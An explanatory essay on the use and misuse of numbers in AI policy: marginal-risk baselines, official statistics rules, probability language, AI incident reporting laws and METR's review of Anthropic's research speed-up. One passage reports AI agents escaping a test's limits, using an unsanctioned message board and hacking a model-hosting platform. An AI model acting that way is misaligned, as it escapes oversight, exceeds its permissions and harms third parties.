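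Critics object mainly to the choice of baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that allowed comparison with rivals' models. Some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. A stricter principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

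Small increases also accumulate. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that raises some risk by no more than 10% above the level with existing models. After eight such releases, the risk has more than doubled:

1.1⁸ = 2.14.

Every release passed the test, but the second would have failed if the baseline had stayed at its level before the first model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and recommends that developers state which baseline they use.

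The companies' defence has some merit. If a dangerous ability is already freely available in a rival's open model, strict safeguards on another model may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues note that this argument doesn't hold for accidents such as bad medical advice, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. A company may also misjudge a rival's safeguards, since it can't see all of them.

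Expressing marginal risk as a percentage increase can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Some risks also have no earlier version to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates misuse risks by starting from how often similar events happened without language models, but acknowledges that loss of control has no such baseline. If only AI creates a risk, the marginal risk is the whole risk, and comparing it with existing tools doesn't make it easier to estimate.

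People who demand evidence of marginal risk should also demand evidence of marginal benefit. In the £500 million scenario for the hypothetical country, AI note-taking saves each family doctor 30 minutes a day compared with typing notes by hand. If ordinary dictation software would already save 20 of those minutes, AI adds only 10, and its benefit falls to about £167 million.

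## Rules and checks for numbers in AI policy

Civil servants, intelligence analysts and doctors work under rules for handling uncertain numbers. Most of these rules could cover claims about AI, but they bind few of the companies and campaigners who make such claims, and the penalty for a breach is often only a critical letter. These rules also can't supply data that nobody has collected. To fill that gap, California and the European Union now require some developers to report serious AI incidents, and Anthropic has let an outside organisation inspect internal evidence about how fast its models are improving.

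### The UK's statistics regulator

The UK Statistics Authority publishes a Code of Practice for Statistics, and its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), checks that departments follow it. A forecast that a consultancy wrote for Google is not an official statistic, but the OSR also expects public bodies to practise "intelligent transparency", which covers "data, statistics and wider analysis" (Markson, 2025, *Statistics regulator calls for greater transparency in government comms*). That phrase is broad enough to include an economic forecast, so the principle applies to a minister who quotes the £400 billion figure, though not to the consultancy that calculated it.

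The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Intelligent transparency review 2025* (2025) treats making figures available as necessary but not sufficient. The AI minister's answer about the £400 billion did not meet even that basic requirement, because Public First had published only an outline of its method.

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) cannot fine anyone or order a correction, so it relies on publicity. In March 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions announced a steep rise in the number of people receiving a health-related benefit without having to look for work. The comparison did not account for people who had moved from an older benefit. The OSR objected publicly, and the department corrected its press release within three weeks, according to Markson's (2025) *DWP corrects ‘entirely misleading’ Universal Credit claim*. The OSR also urged the department to involve its statisticians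 when drafting such releases.

The Authority also writes to opposition politicians. In May 2026 its interim chair, Penny Young, wrote to the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, about a claim on benefit numbers made at Prime Minister's Questions, according to the Office for National Statistics' *FOI reference*.

These letters can change a particular text, but there is less evidence that they change habits. Seven months after the benefits correction, Young (2025), in *Transparency and a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*, was still asking ministers to make transparency the default. Skills England kept publishing the £400 billion forecast for about four months after that letter. According to its page on Intelligent transparency, the OSR wrote to 10 Downing Street about its review in March 2026. But it does not appear to have rebuked anyone over an AI figure.

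### Checking the analysis first

The Aqua Book, a UK government guide that the Treasury first published in 2015, covers the calculations behind figures. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast Main Line rail franchise after finding serious and expensive errors in its own modelling. Ministers then ordered a review of the models that departments relied on, which led to the guide. Under the guide, analysis should be repeatable by someone else and checked by people who did not do the original work. Analysts must also explain the uncertainty, and a named senior official should take responsibility for the whole analysis.

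The guide applies to the government's own £120 billion estimate. The explanatory note on AI Skills Boost that sets out the formula does not name anyone responsible for the model or describe any independent check. Officials may simply have left these details out. But the National Audit Office found in *Financial modelling in government* (2022) that departments followed the guidance unevenly, so readers can't assume the checks took place.

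### Asking a US agency for a correction

In the United States, people affected by inaccurate information from a federal agency can ask the agency to correct it under the Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending law that Congress passed in 2000. The White House budget office's guidelines require influential figures to be reproducible, within limits. They also cover an outside party's figures if an agency presents them in a way that suggests it agrees. An agency that repeated a security vendor's statistic on AI-driven attacks might therefore have to defend it. This would interrupt citation laundering at the point where a weak figure gains authority from the agency that repeats it.

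One successful request concerned the Florida panther. In 2004 Andrew Eller, a biologist at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, and a campaign group challenged the agency's science. The agency had treated every known panther as a breeding adult and had inferred the panthers' habitat from where they rested during the day. It admitted errors in 2005 and agreed to correct its documents.

But the act has large gaps. The guidelines exempt press releases, where many of the worst AI statistics appear. Congress is not an agency, so nobody could use the act to challenge the Senate staff's estimate of 97 million lost jobs. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act gives people no right to sue for accurate information. Businesses can also use correction requests to slow regulation. The Washington Post found in 2004 that industry had filed most of the early requests with large economic or regulatory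 stakes.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

US intelligence agencies follow a directive called ICD 203, which grew out of reforms after their mistaken judgements about Iraqi weapons. It gives words of probability fixed ranges, so that "likely", for example, means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Analysts report their confidence separately, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning, and should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

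In January 2025 the CIA used this distinction when it judged, with "low confidence", that Covid-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. Readers could see which origin the agency favored and how little evidence supported its view. A survey result on human extinction from AI also needs both a likelihood and a confidence level. The AI researchers' median of 5% is on the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" on the directive's scale, and the lack of any precedent or accepted theory would justify low confidence.

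Fixed definitions work only if readers know them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested how people interpreted the intelligence agencies' terms. Interpretations varied widely, but people came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. A writer who uses "likely" about AI can add "(55–80%)" after it.

Medicine has a similar system, GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence from high to very low. Randomised trials start high and observational studies usually start low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, small samples or conflicting results, and can raise it if an effect is very large. They decide separately how strongly to recommend a treatment. By GRADE's criteria for certainty, the interviews behind the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail would start low and drop to very low, because the sample was small and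 the measure of success was unclear.

Policymakers can still act on evidence that is rated low. In 2007 a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for patients with H5N1 bird flu on very low-quality evidence, because the disease killed so many of those it infected. GRADE makes such exceptions visible but evidently does not prevent them, and they can become routine. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) found that 55.5% of the strong recommendations in the organisation's guidelines from 2007 to 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

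### Reporting serious AI incidents

All these systems grade or correct existing evidence. A duty to report AI incidents would produce better evidence, so governments would no longer depend on what a security company sees among its customers.

California's SB 53, the successor to the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of these incidents that does not identify the companies.

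California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model evades its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If nobody was injured, that incident probably counts only if it meets the criteria for deception. A year with no reports under SB 53 could therefore still include serious incidents.

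The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) contains a letter about the same incident from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Onwurah asked the AI minister which reporting requirements covered such events and whether they were adequate.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. The first has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must also track such incidents, and the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and allows 15 days to report most incidents and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, some until as late as August 2028.

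### Counting layoffs and measuring the AI economy

A bill introduced in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would make large American companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, but it is still a proposal. New York State already collects similar information. Since March 2025, its form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if automation or AI was a reason. Early in 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of about 160 companies had ticked it.

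Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI. Both counts could be accurate, since they cover different places. But a company may also prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient and tell the state that business was slow. A legal duty to report would not solve this problem unless it defined when AI has caused a layoff. It would also miss people whom companies never hired, and the French and American studies found signs of trouble for young people in hiring.

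In a UK parliamentary debate, a speaker said employers should have a duty to disclose their use of AI (Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI*). AI use would be easier to define than an AI layoff. The UK government has also set up a Future of Work Unit to provide "authoritative evidence" on AI and jobs. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a plan to measure AI's part in the economy with official figures, which would not depend on companies that sell AI.

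Official data could still be poor. The UK's Office for National Statistics has struggled with its surveys, and in November 2026 its parent body, the UK Statistics Authority, acknowledged falling response rates, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026).

### How a new duty raises the count

Reporting requirements create a new way to misread AI incident data. Suppose developers in a country reported few of their incidents until a law required reporting.

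| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share that developers reported | 5% | 50% |
| Reports received | 50 | 400 |

Reports rise eightfold while incidents fall by a fifth, so a headline about a 700% increase in AI incidents would be wrong even about the direction of change.

Data protection provides a precedent for how reporting rules can affect incident counts. In May 2018 European law began requiring organisations to report many kinds of personal data breach. The UK's Information Commissioner received 3,311 reports in the year to March 2018 and 13,840 in the following year. Because the reporting rules had changed, this increase does not show that British organisations became four times as careless.

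Governments that publish counts of AI incidents could reduce confusion by marking when the rules changed and treating the first few years as a period of adjustment. Deaths and long outages are likely to give a more reliable trend than near misses because they are harder for companies to hide, with or without a law.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some important claims about AI depend on data that only one company holds. METR, the independent organisation whose findings led forecasters to shorten their timelines in November 2026, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examining such data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026) notes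 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models themselves.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free, mainly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

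Most of the team thought it likely that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores that the forecasters relied on. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The other assumptions about test difficulty gave a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa explains that most of them fitted the data about as well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

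Staff impressions produced a much larger number. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it were accurate, it would be compatible with a modest overall gain. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and half on waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes:

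50% + (50% ÷ 12) = 54.2% of the original time,

which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

Another of Anthropic's figures has the same problem. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

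### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. The terms of an earlier, lighter review were more restrictive because Anthropic could veto publication altogether, but Anthropic redacted nothing from it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but most of it was too sensitive for Anthropic to make public.

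According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose of outside evaluation is to let evaluators examine safety information that the company cannot publish and report their conclusions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee in a letter on 4 December that publishing the details redacted from METR's report could speed up other developers. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but refused to give the committee the full version.

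The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

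METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report had already proved useful. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

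METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

### What an outside reader can conclude

A reader can reasonably believe that knowledgeable people with unusual access found signs of a large acceleration. In the intelligence agencies' terms, it is "likely", with low or moderate confidence, that the rate has roughly doubled. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but this adds little support because the company supplied the data.

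The assessment covers one developer and tasks with clear answers, so it does not establish that AI as a whole is advancing twice as fast, or that Anthropic's models are twice as useful in ordinary work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

News stories and commentary omitted or misstated these limits almost immediately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic "is developing" its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, omitting both "likely" and "well-specified tasks". Mowshowitz called the range of 1.3 to three a "CI", or confidence interval, although METR had said only that those values would not surprise it.

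Confidential disclosure to Byrne's committee would let a second group examine the evidence. Unlike METR, the MPs do not depend on Anthropic's goodwill for future access, but they would need technical help to judge the evidence, and the public would still have to trust them. A time limit on redactions would also help. Details of a training method that are worth hiding in 2026 may be common knowledge two years later, and publishing them then would let others check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.

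### A checklist for citing a number

Anyone who puts a number in a policy document can check seven things first.

1. Original source: find the document where the number first appeared, and cite that one.
2. Definition: write down exactly what the number counts, including the place and the year.
3. Denominator: give the total that the number is a share of.
4. Method: find out whether someone counted, estimated, forecast or assumed it, and whether another person could repeat the work.
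5. Range: quote the low and high values along with the middle one.
6. Funder: name whoever paid for the work and what they might gain from it.
7. Expiry date: decide when to stop using the number unless someone has updated it.

The government's £120 billion figure does fairly well, though even its source is easy to mistake. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government whip, told Parliament that the OECD's estimate of extra productivity growth was "equivalent to adding £55-140 billion" in 2030. The government used much the same wording in its interim response to the adoption plans of its AI champions. Officials in the science department calculated the amounts in pounds, though a hurried reader would credit them to the OECD. The officials did not publish their calculation until January 2026.

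The £120 billion is probably in 2024 prices. Officials started their calculation from output of £2,568 billion in 2024 and added about 10.6% growth by 2030. That is roughly 1.7% a year, which looks like growth after inflation.

| Check | Known about the £120 billion | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | A science department calculation that starts from OECD estimates; its middle result is £117 billion | Confirmation that £120 billion is that result rounded up |
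| Definition | Extra output in the single year 2030 from AI adoption | The price basis, and whether the baseline forecast already includes gains from AI |
| Denominator | £2,840 billion of output in 2030, so about 4% | Nothing important |
| Method | A published formula, which also reproduces the low and high results | Exact adoption rates, since officials inferred them from a chart in the OECD's paper |
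| Range | £55 billion to £140 billion, in an answer that calls the estimates "hugely uncertain" | Any probability that the true value lies inside it |
| Funder | The government, which promotes AI adoption | A description of any independent check |
| Expiry date | Growth forecasts from March 2025, and an assumption that AI's abilities would not improve significantly | A date for the promised update |

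The central estimate of £120 billion is £65 billion above the low end of the range and only £20 billion below the high end. Anyone who quotes it alone hides that the range leaves more room for a lower figure than for a higher one.

A minister could give an estimate's source, date, range and an assumption behind it in one sentence: "In January 2026 the science department estimated that, if AI's abilities did not improve significantly, AI adoption could add about £117 billion, or 4%, to British output in 2030, with scenarios from £55 billion to £140 billion."
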